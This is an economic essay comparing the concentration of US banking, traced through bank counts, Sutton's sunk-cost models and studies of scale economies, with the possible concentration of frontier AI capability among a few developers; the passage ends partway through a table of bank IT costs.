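# Will the Fixed Costs of Frontier AI Concentrate Capability as Information Technology Concentrated Banking?

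## The comparison between banking and frontier AI

The United States had more than 12,000 commercial banks in 1983 and fewer than 4,000 in 2023. The top four banks' share of deposits rose from less than 15% before 1994 to over 40%, then levelled off after the 2008 financial crisis. *A Quantitative Model of Bank Merger Dynamics* (Corbae, D'Erasmo and Smith, 2026) draws these figures from banks' regulatory filings.

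Information technology is one explanation for the concentration of banking. A computer system that keeps accounts and processes payments costs much the same to build whether the bank is large or small, so a large bank can spread the cost over more customers. Frontier AI, the most capable AI at any given time, seems to have a similar cost structure, since developers spend a great deal before they have any customers and fairly little on each customer afterwards. If such costs concentrated banking, they may also leave the most capable AI systems with a few organisations. The comparison depends on this explanation of what happened in banking, which is open to dispute because Congress and the states were lifting old limits on where banks could operate during the same years.

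### Counting banks

Published counts of American banks differ by thousands, mostly because some count companies and others count charters, which are licences to operate as a bank. One holding company (a parent company that owns banks) can have several charters. Corbae and colleagues count each top holding company once. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) usually counts charters, and its totals include thrifts, the savings institutions that specialise in home loans. The FDIC's *Structural Change Among Community and Noncommunity Banks* (2012) reports 17,901 charters held by 14,886 organisations in 1984, and 7,357 charters held by 6,720 organisations in 2011.

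The gap goes back to state law. In 1984 only 16 states let banks open branches freely within their borders, and 42 restricted combinations with banks from other states. A company that wanted to do business in a second town often had to charter a separate bank there, which the FDIC says artificially inflated the number of charters. After these limits were lifted, most importantly by the Riegle-Neal Act of 1994, which let banks branch across state lines, holding companies merged their own banks into one. Of the 15,432 charters that disappeared between 1984 and 2011, 32% were lost to these internal mergers, 49% to mergers with unaffiliated banks, and 17% to failures. The FDIC's *Structural Change Among Community and Noncommunity Banks* (2020) compares an internal merger to combining the divisions of a single company. Such a merger doesn't change the number of independent competitors.

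A charter count therefore overstates the fall. Commercial bank charters peaked at 14,496 in 1984, according to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, and the FDIC counted 3,815 at the end of 2025, a drop of 74%. The drop is closer to two thirds when counted by holding company. Including savings institutions, the FDIC (2026) counted 4,238 insured charters in the second quarter of 2026.

Most of the growth at the top came through takeovers. JPMorgan Chase, for instance, was formed from Chemical, Manufacturers Hanover, Chase Manhattan and J.P. Morgan through mergers in 1991, 1996 and 2000. The four largest banking organisations of 2011 (JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America, Citigroup and Wells Fargo) held 6.2% of the industry's assets in 1984 and 44.2% in 2011, according to the FDIC. The 1984 figure is so low because the FDIC tracks the same four organisations back in time, whereas Corbae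 and colleagues take the four largest banks in each year. But the banks that these four would later acquire, directly or indirectly, already held another 31.4% of assets in 1984. So the four seem to have gained share mainly by absorbing other banks, and much less by winning customers from them. Technology could have contributed to this, since a bank with good systems can move an acquired bank's accounts onto them, but the takeovers could also be explained without it.

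### What a frontier developer does

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. To train a model, the developer first runs vast amounts of text, code and other data through a neural network on many thousands of specialised chips, adjusting the network's internal numbers, called parameters, until it predicts that data well. The developer then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts hard problems with checkable answers and the behaviour that led to correct ones is strengthened. Once the model is trained, the developer serves it by running copies on chips in data centres to answer users' requests. It charges by subscription or by the token, a chunk of text usually a little shorter than a word. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) lists the price of Claude Fable 5.2 as $8 per million tokens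 that a customer sends and $40 per million that the model returns.

Few companies work at this level, but a fair number of sellers are not far behind. *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind "and maybe xAI" in the leading group. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares models over time using an index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. On 3 December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score of any publicly available model, 368. The best open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, was the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro with 337, a score that an Anthropic model had reached 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. A September ranking in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) has closed models in the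 top four places and open ones in the next four.

### Costs and concentration

A fixed cost stays the same however much a firm produces, while marginal cost is the cost of producing one more unit or serving one more customer. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an accounts system costs a bank $10 million a year and that each account adds $20 in statements and phone calls. A bank with 10,000 accounts then pays $1,020 per account, and a bank with 10 million accounts pays $21. Economists call this fall in average cost as output rises economies of scale. A bank with 100 million accounts pays $20.10 per account, only 90 cents less than the bank with 10 million. A given fixed cost therefore puts very small firms at a severe disadvantage but makes little difference between large firms and even larger ones.

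A sunk cost is money that a firm cannot recover if it leaves the market. Many, but not all, fixed costs are sunk. A bank that closes can sell its headquarters, but the software it wrote for its own branches is worth little to anyone else. AI developers also have both kinds of cost. Their chips keep some resale value, while the money they spent training a model cannot be recovered once rivals offer a better one.

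Market concentration is how much of the sales or deposits the largest firms hold. Measures of it include the top-four share and the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), which is the sum of the squares of every firm's percentage share and reaches 10,000 when there is a single seller. These two measures can give very different impressions of the same industry. If four banks each hold 10% of deposits and thousands of small banks divide the rest, the top-four share is 40% but the HHI is barely above 400. The Mercatus Center's *Historical Perspectives on the Number of Banks* says US banking may not be concentrated nationally by standard measures. Local concentration also matters because many people and small businesses bank near home. According to the Cato Institute, the HHI rose from 322 in 1994 to 1,175 in 2019 in New York, and from 167 to 817 in Chicago. Both cities still stayed far below 2,500,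 the level at which the Department of Justice then called a market highly concentrated.

Capability concentration is how few organisations can use the most capable AI systems, whatever their share of sales. If ten developers each have a tenth of the market, the top-four share is 40% and the HHI is 1,000, which would concern few competition lawyers. If one of the ten then trains a model far better than anything on sale and keeps it for its own engineers, nobody's sales change and neither measure moves, even though only one organisation can use the most capable system.

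Milder versions of this happened in 2026. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's coding agent Codex, wrote in September that the company's Astra model was "probably our biggest competitive advantage while it wasn't generally available", and that the jump in productivity had brought some of the team's plans forward by six months (quoted in Liberty, 2026, *Living One Model Ahead*). This is one manager's impression, and it flatters the product, but it describes the mechanism. Brinton's *If it's not safe for the public* estimates, from a chart by the evaluation group METR, that between late February and late September the models available to most Anthropic staff averaged about five points higher on a capability index than the ones the public could use.

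Other arrangements fall in between. TechSpot's *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly* reports that from April Anthropic gave about 150 organisations a preview of its Mythos model, while the public waited until June for Fable 5. The November versions of Fable and Mythos share one underlying model. Everyone can use Fable, which has safeguards against misuse in biology and cybersecurity, but organisations in those fields must apply to use Mythos.

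This restriction does not follow from fixed costs, since a company that has already paid for training would normally want as many customers as it can find. The pressure to restrict comes from safety concerns. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported in November that staff at both companies worry about releasing what they have built. According to the summary by Parekh (2026), in *The Labs 'Live in the Future', and Fear It*, one option under internal debate is to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Capability could therefore concentrate for reasons with no counterpart in the history of bank computing. Conversely, a market with a single developer that sold its best model to anyone would have an HHI of 10,000 but very little capability concentration, for as long as the developer kept selling.

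### The argument from banking

Laid out in steps, the argument is this:

1. Information technology imposed large fixed costs on banks.
2. These costs gave large banks lower unit costs or better products than small banks had.
3. That advantage is why banking concentrated.
4. Frontier AI has the same cost structure.
5. Nothing else in AI offsets it.

Therefore capability will concentrate in a few organisations.

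Large fixed costs (premise 1) do not guarantee an advantage for large banks (premise 2), because a small bank can rent its software from a specialist instead of paying to build it. Corbae and colleagues, whose work supplies the headline figures, do not settle whether fixed costs give large banks an advantage. They assume fixed costs in their model of bank mergers, citing earlier research, some of it their own, that found increasing returns in banking. They set out to explain how the industry changed once the 1994 law made nationwide expansion possible.

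The argument depends mostly on the causal claim in premise 3. Large banks might well have had cheaper systems, and banking might still have concentrated because the law stopped forbidding it. In that case the banking record would be no evidence about AI. AI could still concentrate, but anyone who expects it to would have to argue from the economics of AI itself.

The economists Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra argue this way in the Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Neural Network Effects*. They say that the growing fixed costs of training and the relatively low costs of running a trained model push the market towards significant concentration. They also point to economies of scope, since the same outlay on one model can support products for copyediting, coding and medical diagnosis. Goldstein and Salib agree that training is enormously expensive and that answering each further question is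 cheap, so they accept most of premise 4. But they reject premise 5, because they think followers can train a model as good as the leader's about six months later for a fraction of the money, which keeps prices down however much the leader spent. Premise 5 is hard to defend in any case, because it rules out every possible offset and a single strong one would refute it.

Two further problems would remain even if all five premises were true. First, the evidence from banking concerns shares of deposits, while the conclusion concerns access to capability, so the argument needs an extra step to show that few sellers would mean few users. Second, American banking has four giants and several thousand other banks, most of them small, so an AI industry that followed the same path would have a few dominant firms and many small ones, not a monopoly. The scholars Goldstein and Salib are responding to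 compare AI with nineteenth-century railways, a much more alarming precedent than banking.

The comparison also depends on who is being compared to banks. If it is frontier developers, the training run corresponds to a bank's computer system, and the developer with the most customers spreads the cost of training most widely. Concentration would then mean that fewer and fewer companies can build a frontier model.

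Banks can equally well be compared to deployers, the firms that use AI models built by others in their own work or products. Developers then correspond to core providers, the companies that sell banks the central software for keeping accounts and processing transactions. A deployer pays for the model by the token, so a small firm pays only for what it uses. Its fixed costs come from connecting the model to its records, checking the output and retraining staff, and a large firm can spread those costs over more work. In this comparison, concentration would mean large deployers gaining an advantage over small ones in the same industry.

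Concentration could occur among deployers but not developers, or the reverse. A dozen developers could compete fiercely while the largest deployers still took most of the benefit, or a single developer could supply every firm in the country on equal terms. Some companies are both developers and deployers. Amazon trains a model and runs businesses that can use it, and a developer that reserves its best model for its own engineers is that model's only deployer.

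## When fixed costs concentrate an industry and when they do not

The number of developers or banks a market can support depends on the cost of entry and on how much customers spend. Economists usually study this with a two-stage model. Firms first decide whether to enter, and each entrant pays a sunk cost F. The entrants then compete for customers, who spend S in total.

### Free entry with a given fixed cost

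Duvall and Ford (2001), in *Changing Industry Structure*, work through the simplest version. All firms sell the same product, and customers spend the same total whatever the price. Each firm decides how much to produce on the assumption that its rivals won't change their output, which economists call Cournot competition. With N identical firms the price settles at N/(N − 1) times marginal cost, so each firm keeps 1/N of its revenue after paying its marginal costs. Its revenue is S/N, so its profit before subtracting F is S/N². New firms enter until that profit only just covers F. Setting S/N² equal to F gives

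N = √(S/F)

If S = 100 and F = 1, the market holds 10 firms. If F rises to 4, it holds 5. If S then rises to 400, it holds 10 again, because only the ratio of S to F matters. So we can't predict how many firms will survive in a market just from knowing that it costs $10 billion to enter. The formula gives 3 firms if customers spend $90 billion and 10 if they spend $1 trillion.

The number of firms grows with the square root of market size because entry lowers prices. Five firms charge 25% more than marginal cost and ten firms charge 11% more, so a market has to grow fourfold to support twice as many firms.

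Duvall and Ford also vary the toughness of price competition by multiplying S by a number φ, which is 1 in the Cournot case and falls towards 0 as firms undercut each other more aggressively. With S = 100, F = 1 and φ = ¼, the market holds 5 firms instead of 10, and they charge only about 5% more than marginal cost. This market is more concentrated than the Cournot one, but its prices are lower. At φ = 0, known as Bertrand competition, any two firms would push the price down to marginal cost and neither would recover F, so only one firm enters, and it charges the monopoly price.

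Low prices among many sellers may therefore not last. Korinek and Vipra wrote for the Institute for New Economic Thinking when training a frontier model cost hundreds of millions of dollars. They compared price competition among AI developers to the Bertrand model and noted reports that the leading labs were barely covering their variable costs. In the Bertrand model, firms in that position either leave the market or find a way to raise prices. Real firms can put this off for as long as investors cover their losses.

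The formula also shows how a change in the law could reduce the number of firms in an industry without any new technology. Suppose ten towns each have S = 100 and F = 1, and banks may not cross town lines. Each town has 10 banks, for a total of 100. If the law then lets any bank serve all ten towns after paying F once, the towns become a single market with S = 1,000 and room for about 32 banks. About two thirds of the banks disappear, although customers in each town can now choose among 32 instead of 10. No bank would have a reason to close without fixed costs, but those costs were already there, and the change in the law triggered the closures.

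### When firms choose how much to spend

The model so far takes F as given, like the price of a licence or of the smallest efficient factory. If F stays fixed while the market grows, the number of firms grows without limit. John Sutton's *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991) studies what happens when firms choose F themselves because spending more buys a better product. Research and advertising are the usual examples of these endogenous sunk costs. An improvement costs the same to develop however many people buy it, so a larger market justifies spending more. F then rises with S, and the ratio S/F can stop growing.

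Ellickson (2000), in *Vertical Product Differentiation and Competition in the Supermarket Industry*, sets out Sutton's model in full. The model adds a stage between entry and price competition, in which each firm picks a quality level u and pays for it. Customers buy whatever offers the most quality per dollar, so a product that is twice as good sells for twice the price. Suppose quality u costs F = u^γ, where γ (gamma) measures how quickly the cost rises with quality.

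Take N − 1 firms offering quality u and one firm offering v. That firm's share of sales works out as

[(N − 1)v − (N − 2)u] / [(N − 1)v + u]

and its profit before fixed costs is S times the square of this share. When v = u the share is 1/N and the profit is S/N², as before. Starting from that point, calculus shows that raising v by 1% raises the profit by 2(N − 1)²/N percent. It also raises the firm's fixed cost by γ percent.

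Two conditions hold once the market has settled. No firm can gain by changing its quality, so the extra profit from a small improvement equals its extra cost. And entry has continued until profit before fixed costs equals F. If the two totals are equal and the two small changes are equal, the percentage changes must be equal too:

2(N − 1)²/N = γ

S has dropped out, so the number of firms no longer depends on the size of the market. It depends only on γ.

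| γ | Cost of doubling quality | Quality bought by ten times the money | Number of firms | Share of sales spent on quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 times as much | 3.2 times as high | 2.6 | 38% |
| 8 | 256 times as much | 33% higher | 5.8 | 17% |
| 20 | about a million times as much | 12% higher | 11.9 | 8% |

Firms come in whole numbers, so the actual numbers would be 2, 5 and 11. With γ = 8, each firm in a market of 100 spends about 3 on quality, and each firm in a market of 400 spends about 12. The extra sales all go into higher spending on quality by the same few firms.

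Steeply diminishing returns to spending leave room for more firms. If spending ten times as much improves quality by only 12%, outspending rivals is a poor way to win their customers, so firms stop increasing their spending sooner. Concentration is highest where extra spending improves quality a lot.

Sutton's cost function is slightly more general than u^γ, because it includes a separate set-up cost that firms pay even at the minimum quality. The number of firms approaches the same limit as the market becomes very large, but the path depends on the set-up cost. In a small market, firms stay at the minimum quality and their number follows the square-root formula. With F = u^γ and γ = 8, the number rises to 5.8 when S reaches about 34 and then stays there. With a higher set-up cost, it keeps rising slowly towards the limit. With a lower one, it rises above the limit and then falls back, so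 the market becomes more concentrated as it grows during the fall.

Customers may still be better off in that last case. *Endogenous Sunk Cost, Quality Competition and Welfare* (Ford and Stern, 2011) simulates such a case with γ = 2, in which the number of firms falls slowly from just over three towards 2.6. Prices rise as firms leave, but quality rises faster, so customers get more for each dollar. The simulation uses invented numbers, but it shows that rising concentration need not hurt customers.

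### What the result depends on

First, higher quality has to come from fixed spending and add little to marginal cost. Ellickson's example is computer chips. A faster chip requires a more expensive factory, but each chip need not cost more to make. If quality instead raised the cost of every unit, as better ingredients do, a rival could sell a plainer product for less and keep some customers. A more capable AI model fits this assumption only partly if it also needs more computing to answer each question.

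The result also requires that customers respond strongly to what the money buys. *Entry games and free entry equilibria* (Polo, 2019) illustrates this with a simpler model by the economist Richard Schmalensee. Prices are fixed, firms compete only by advertising, and a number e measures how readily customers switch to the firm that advertises more. If e is 1 or less, the number of firms grows without limit as the market grows, just as it does when F is given, so an industry can fragment even when firms choose their own sunk costs. If e is between 1 and 2, the number of firms can never exceed e/(e − 1), which is 6 firms at e = 1.2 and 3 firms at e = 1.5.

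Sutton later proved a more general theorem, which Ellickson restates. Suppose a firm that spends three times as much as any rival on fixed costs could always earn at least 30% of total customer spending, S, before subtracting those costs. Then the largest firm must have at least 10% of sales, however large the market. If every firm had less, none could afford to spend more than 10% of S, so a newcomer could spend three times as much as any of them for under 30% of S and make a profit. The theorem doesn't assume identical firms or Cournot competition. But it gives only a minimum level of concentration, and a market can be much more concentrated for other reasons. The table's figure of 5.8 firms comes from one particular model, and such figures shouldn't be used as forecasts.

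This argument holds only if the newcomer keeps its lead long enough to earn back what it spent. If rivals can soon match its quality for much less money, the spending isn't worthwhile and the theorem doesn't apply. For frontier AI, this may be the assumption most open to doubt.

Ellickson shows that Sutton's model also holds when fixed spending lowers the cost of each unit instead of improving the product, because customers who care only about quality per dollar don't mind whether quality rises or the price falls. A bank that spends heavily on computers to make each transaction cheaper could therefore set off the same kind of contest as one that spends on better service.

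The best evidence for the mechanism comes from food shops. Sutton's book compares twenty food and drink markets across six countries, but differences between industries and countries are hard to measure consistently. Ellickson instead compares American cities within one industry. Supermarkets compete by building bigger stores with more selection, while small grocery stores compete mostly on location. As cities get larger, the minimum share of the top four supermarket firms levels off above 30%, while for small grocery stores it falls below 10%. The supermarket figure hardly changed between 1972 and 1998. Ellickson's later paper, *Does Sutton apply to supermarkets?*, finds that four to six firms take most of the sales in each of 51 American markets, whatever the market's size. Larger markets have more firms, but the additional ones run low-quality stores.

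### What customers would pay for capability

Applying Sutton's model to AI requires a value for γ. Scaling laws do not directly provide one, because they relate the computing used in training to an AI model's performance, while Sutton's model defines quality, u, by what customers would pay. If u doubles, customers pay twice as much, but a doubled test score does not imply that they would.

Suppose, with invented figures, that spending ten times as much on a model raises its score on a test from 80 to 88. If customers would pay 10% more for the better model, γ is about 24 and the market has room for 14 firms. But the same spending and the same rise in score might make the model reliable enough to finish a job that someone previously had to check at every step, and customers might pay three times as much. Then γ is about 2.1 and the market has room for between two and three firms.

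Both could be true at once for different customers. Someone who wants an email tidied up gains little from a better AI model once current ones do that well, while a drug company may pay a great deal for a small improvement. The economic model assumes that all customers value quality in the same way, so it cannot describe a market in which a few developers compete for the hardest work and dozens sell cheap AI models for everything else. Duvall and Ford point out that Sutton's cost function also rules out thresholds, which means it assumes spending pays off from the first dollar. That assumption is doubtful if an AI model is worth little for some task until it can do all of it.

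Claims that AI must concentrate because training costs are rising, or that it won't because returns are diminishing, also need evidence on what buyers pay for more capable models when cheaper ones are available.

### Dominant banks in American cities

Banks spend on quality too, for instance by opening branches, installing cash machines, hiring more staff and advertising. American authorities have generally weighed the market power a merger might create against the efficiency it might bring. In *Policy Implications of Endogenous Sunk Fixed Costs in Banking*, the economist David VanHoose suggests that the focus on this trade-off may be misplaced, because if competition in quality keeps concentration above some minimum, a few large banks will tend to predominate anyway.

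The initial results behind that suggestion come from work like *Market Structure and Quality* (Dick, 2002), which looked at 331 metropolitan areas in 1999, from small cities with a handful of banks to Chicago with 255. Dick defined a city's dominant banks as the largest ones that together held just over half of its deposits, and called the rest the fringe. Sutton's theory predicts that larger cities will have about as many dominant banks as smaller ones, and that their banks will spend more on quality. If banks did not choose their fixed costs, a city twenty times as large should have about four and a half times as many banks of every kind.

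The number of dominant banks barely changed with city size. Dick's figures imply an average of 2.6 in cities of 100,000 to 200,000 people and 2.7 in cities of more than two million, and 82% of all cities had two or three. Average HHI was 1,948 in the smaller cities and 1,696 in the larger ones, a small fall for such a large difference in population. Larger cities had many more banks, but nearly all of the additional ones were in the fringe. The published version, *Market Size, Service Quality, and Competition in Banking* (Dick, 2007), reports the same pattern.

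The evidence on quality is weaker. Of Dick's five measures, three rose with the size of the city: branches per square mile, the number of states in which a bank operated, and salaries, which were about $2,000 higher for each doubling of population. Staff per branch and the age of the bank showed no clear relation to city size. Within cities, dominant banks scored higher than fringe banks on all five, with 42 employees per branch against 26 and more than five times the branch density. But a bank with more deposits will naturally have more branches, so some of this comparison is close to circular. Dick replies that dominant banks also paid about $5,000 more per employee than fringe banks in the same city, which size doesn't explain. The kind of work might explain it, since dominant banks lent more to businesses.

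Dick also argues that ordinary economies of scale cannot explain the pattern, because small cities would then tend towards a single dominant bank, and she writes that no city had only one. But her table lists 14 cities with only one dominant bank, including four of the 22 smallest. This doesn't overturn the main result, but economies of scale may explain more of the pattern than she allows.

Customers paid for the quality they got. Dominant banks charged higher fees than fringe banks and paid 3.0% on deposits, compared with 3.2% at fringe banks. Their return on equity was 33%, compared with 24% for the fringe. Dick concludes that merger authorities should ask how many dominant banks would remain in a city after a merger. At the time, the authorities treated an unusually large number of competitors as a reason to be more lenient, but those competitors may do little to restrain the dominant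 banks if most of them are in the fringe.

None of this explains why American banking as a whole became more concentrated. In her doctoral thesis, *Essays on market structure, competition and consumer behavior*, Dick (2002) finds that concentration rose dramatically at the regional level after deregulation, while the structure of metropolitan markets barely changed. A few banks had already dominated each city, and now the same few were becoming dominant in more and more cities. Competition in quality can explain why a few banks dominated each city, but the same banks could dominate cities across the country only after the law allowed nationwide branching. Dick also attributes much of the increase in quality to that legal change, because it let banks offer larger networks.

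None of the five measures captures computing either. The banks Dick studied competed mainly through branches, and later technology may have weakened the advantage of having many of them. Koont (2023) finds that digital platforms increased competition for deposits and loans, because mid-sized banks with good platforms but few branches gained market share.

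## Whether large banks have lower costs

The argument from banking depends on large banks having lower unit costs or better products than small ones. Economists have tested whether large banks have lower costs since at least the early 1970s, and for decades most concluded that a bank stops gaining from size while it is still small. As late as 2010, Alan Greenspan, the former chair of the Federal Reserve, wrote that its researchers had found no economies of scale beyond a modest-sized institution. Hughes (2016) quotes and disputes this claim in *Does Scale Define the Winners in Banking?*, and lists eleven studies that found economies of scale at large banks.

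### Measuring economies of scale

Most of these studies use a cost function, an equation for the lowest cost of producing a given amount of lending and other bank services at given wages and interest rates. Economists estimate the equation from the accounts of many banks, then calculate the cost elasticity, the percentage by which cost rises when every output rises by 1%. An elasticity of 0.9 means that 10% more output adds about 9% to costs, so average cost falls as the bank grows. If the elasticity is 1, average cost stays the same, and if it is above 1, average cost rises.

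The invented bank described earlier pays $10 million a year for its accounts system and $20 for each account. With 10,000 accounts, its elasticity is 0.02, because nearly all its costs are fixed. With 10 million accounts it is 0.95, and with 100 million it is 0.995. If spreading one fixed cost were the only benefit of size, the largest banks would have elasticities so close to 1 that economists would struggle to detect any benefit.

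Real banks are harder to measure. They have no single output, so Wheelock and Wilson (2011), in *Do Large Banks Have Lower Costs?*, count five: consumer loans, business loans, property loans, securities, and fee-earning business that doesn't appear on the balance sheet. The mix also changes with size, and a bank that trades derivatives has different costs from one that lends to farmers. Risky loans take more work to check and monitor. Creditors may also charge a very large bank less interest because they consider it too big to fail, meaning they expect the government to rescue it. If a cost function ignores this, the bank's lower borrowing costs can look like efficiency.

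### Why the findings changed

Early studies found economies of scale only up to $100 million to $200 million of assets, according to Wheelock and Wilson. Above that, average costs seemed flat or rising. Their own study uses 887,369 quarterly observations on American commercial banks from 1984 to 2006 and finds economies of scale at most banks, including the largest holding companies. They report that Feng and Serletis found the same for each of 292 banks with at least $1 billion of assets. Hughes and Mester (2013), in *Who Said Large Banks Don't Experience Scale Economies?*, also find large economies. Their average cost elasticity for 2010 is 0.80 overall and 0.70 for banks with more than $100 billion of assets.

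Technology could explain the change. Wheelock and Wilson mention the high fixed costs of computers and software, and note that better data on borrowers has reduced small banks' advantage of knowing their customers personally. They also point out that ending branching restrictions made it cheaper for a bank to be large.

Better methods seem to explain more of it, though. Wheelock and Wilson find economies of scale throughout their period, even in 1984, when other economists were failing to find them. Hughes and Mester get similar results from 1994 and 2010 data. They also ran a standard cost function on the same banks, so differences between its results and those of their preferred model come from the method, not the banks' technology. The standard function gave elasticities of 1.07 for 2003, 1.03 for 2007 and 1.02 for 2010, which would mean that size slightly raises average costs. Their preferred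 model gives 0.85, 0.88 and 0.80 for those years.

Economists using the older methods fitted a single equation with a fixed shape to banks of every size, so thousands of small banks largely determined the estimated cost curve for a few giants. Wheelock and Wilson tested whether one such equation could fit all banks and easily rejected it. They instead estimated each bank's costs mainly from banks of similar size and type at around the same time.

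Hughes and Mester concentrate on risk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a bank doubles in size. Its borrowers are now in more places, so a slump in one region hurts it less, and it could run the bigger loan book at the old level of risk for 1.7 times the cost. But its managers use the extra safety to make riskier loans, which take more checking and monitoring, and total cost doubles. A standard cost function then shows an elasticity of 1, even though size lowered the bank's average cost at any given level of risk. Hughes and Mester try to avoid this problem by estimating how managers trade profit against risk and deriving costs from that choice.

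Their result disappears without this correction, so it depends heavily on the correction being right. Wheelock and Wilson also find economies of scale without modelling managers' attitudes to risk, which is some reassurance. Loretta Mester co-wrote five of the eleven studies that Hughes lists, so they are not fully independent.

In 2010 the elasticity was 0.82 at banks with less than $0.8 billion of assets and 0.70 at those with more than $100 billion, so the largest banks gained proportionally the most from growing. At the invented bank, by contrast, the proportional benefit shrinks as the bank grows. Either large banks have much bigger fixed costs than small ones, or something else makes size valuable. Hughes names several possible explanations besides IT, including better diversification and the advantages of a large payments network.

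Wheelock and Wilson count as costs what a bank spends on deposits, other borrowed money and staff. They take its premises and equipment as given, and they don't count spending on software or data processing. Technology can affect their results only indirectly, for instance by letting a bank employ fewer people, so economies of scale at giant banks are not in themselves evidence about computers.

### The rescue subsidy

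Interest on deposits and other borrowing is a large part of cost in these studies, so one objection is that they partly measure a subsidy. Siegert and Willison (2015), in *Estimating the extent of the 'too big to fail' problem*, explain that creditors who expect a rescue may charge a bank too little for the risks it takes, which gives the bank an implicit government subsidy. Andrew Haldane, in the Bank of England's *On being the right size* (2012), argues that this cheap funding encourages the largest banks to grow even larger, worsening the problem. On this view, a bank can gain from being big even if its technology gives it no advantage.

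Using a standard model, Davies and Tracey (2014) find economies of scale at large banks in *Too Big to Be Efficient?*. They then replace the price of these banks' debt with an estimate of what creditors would charge if they expected no rescue. According to Kovner, Vickery and Zhou (2014), in *Do Big Banks Have Lower Operating Costs?*, the economies of scale disappear after this adjustment.

Hughes and Mester reply that Davies and Tracey used the wrong cost function. In their own model, they assigned every bank above $100 billion the median interest rates that smaller banks paid, and the economies of scale hardly changed. But this test keeps an equation estimated partly from subsidised banks, whose size and riskiness may themselves result from the subsidy. Hughes and Mester also estimated the equation without the banks above $100 billion, used it to predict those banks' costs, and again found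 similar economies of scale. This is a long extrapolation, because some of the excluded banks were more than ten times as large as any bank left in the sample.

European evidence gives the objection some support. Beccalli, Anolli and Borello (2015), in *Are European banks too big?*, studied 103 listed banks and found especially large economies of scale at the biggest. These came mainly from banks that did more investment banking and had less capital, and so relied more on borrowed money. Such banks gain most from a rescue guarantee, but they could also be efficient for other reasons. Ratnovski and colleagues, in *Bank Size and Systemic Risk*, accept that subsidies may make banks too large, but say that economies of scale can't be dismissed and that the best size for a bank is uncertain.

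### Running costs

Kovner and colleagues instead study noninterest expense, which covers pay, premises, IT, legal fees and other running costs, but not interest or loan losses. They use 58,217 quarterly filings by 2,810 American bank holding companies between 2001 and 2012. For each filing, they divide noninterest expense by revenue (net interest income plus all other income) and test whether the ratio falls as total assets rise. Across the industry, noninterest expense averaged 66 cents per dollar of revenue.

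In simple comparisons, large banks have modestly lower costs. Mary Bongers of the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City reports that in 2025 median noninterest expense was 2.68% of assets at banks with less than $250 million in assets, 2.56% at all community banks (those below $10 billion) and 2.28% at banks above $10 billion. These figures don't adjust for the large differences in what small and large banks do. In the 2001–2012 filings, trading assets made up 16% of total assets at the largest 1% of holding companies and 0.04% at the smallest half.

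When Kovner and colleagues adjust only for the date, doubling a bank's assets goes with a fall of 0.9 cents in running costs per dollar of revenue. When they also control for the bank's assets, risk, sources of income, funding, organisation and home state, the fall is 2.9 cents. (Hughes's slides present the same estimate as a 4.15% fall for each 1% of growth, which overstates it more than sixtyfold.)

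Part of the difference between 0.9 and 2.9 cents comes from controlling for organisational complexity. The largest 1% of holding companies had 962 subsidiaries on average, while those below the median size had four, and companies with more subsidiaries had higher costs. The 2.9-cent figure therefore describes a bank that doubles in size without becoming more complex, which may be hard to do. Without the controls, Kovner and colleagues find no clear fall in costs among the largest 5% of companies. When they divide costs by assets instead of revenue, they find a fall across the whole sample only after adding controls.

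With the controls, costs fall with size in every size group, and the estimated fall is steepest among the largest 1%. That estimate is imprecise because the group contains only about 14 companies at a time. Still, the paper finds no size at which the advantage stops.

The paper's best-known figure is that another $1 billion of assets saves an average-sized holding company $1 million to $2 million a year. The supporting calculation gives $0.8 million with few controls and $1.7 million with all of them. The average company has $9.1 billion of assets, far more than the $424 million average for the smaller half of the sample. It spends about $267 million a year on running costs, so growing by $1 billion, or 11%, would add nearly $30 million if costs grew as fast as assets. The saving is 3% to 6% of that increase, so costs still grow almost as fast as assets.

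Costs vary much more among banks of the same size than they do with size. Size alone explains less than 1% of the variation in the cost ratio. A quarter of the filings show running costs below 58 cents per dollar of revenue, and a quarter show more than 74 cents. If each doubling in size saves 2.9 cents, a bank would have to grow about fiftyfold to get from 74 cents to 58. Kovner and colleagues add that good management may both help banks grow and keep their costs down, and that large banks may have lower costs because they bargain harder with suppliers and employees. In either case, the estimates would overstate what size itself saves.

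Estimates of what it would cost to limit the size of banks vary widely. Kovner and colleagues calculate that shrinking each of the six largest companies to 4% of GDP, or $657 billion in 2012, would raise running costs by a total of $1.8 billion to $3.9 billion a quarter, or 2% to 5% of what the six were spending. Hughes reports an estimate by Wheelock and Wilson that replacing the four largest banks of 2009 with banks of $1 trillion each would raise total costs by 9%, and one by Hughes and Mester that halving the 17 largest would raise them by 23%. The calculations use different limits and measures of cost, so they needn't agree, but citing only one would leave out much of the disagreement.

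### How much of the saving comes from IT

The filings also show where large banks save. Kovner and colleagues separated IT from items such as postage and legal fees by sorting about 5,500 different descriptions, some misspelled, that banks had entered under "other expenses." The table uses their estimates with all controls.

| Expense | Cost per $100 of revenue | Fall in this cost when a bank doubles in size | Share of the total saving |
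|---|---|---|---|
| All running costs | $66.32 | 4.3% | 100% |
| Staff pay | $32.44 | 5.1% | 57% |
| Premises and equipment | $7.64 | 3.3% | 9% |
| Corporate overhead | $4.77 | 4.9% | 8% |
| IT and data processing | $3.23 | 4.6% | 5% |
| Legal | $1.79 | 4.6% | 3% |

The Financial Services Forum, a trade group for large banks, converted these estimates into dollars for 2017. It calculated that an average holding company that grew by 10% would save $5.9 million a year, including $3.4 million on pay and $0.3 million on IT. The proportions match those in the paper.

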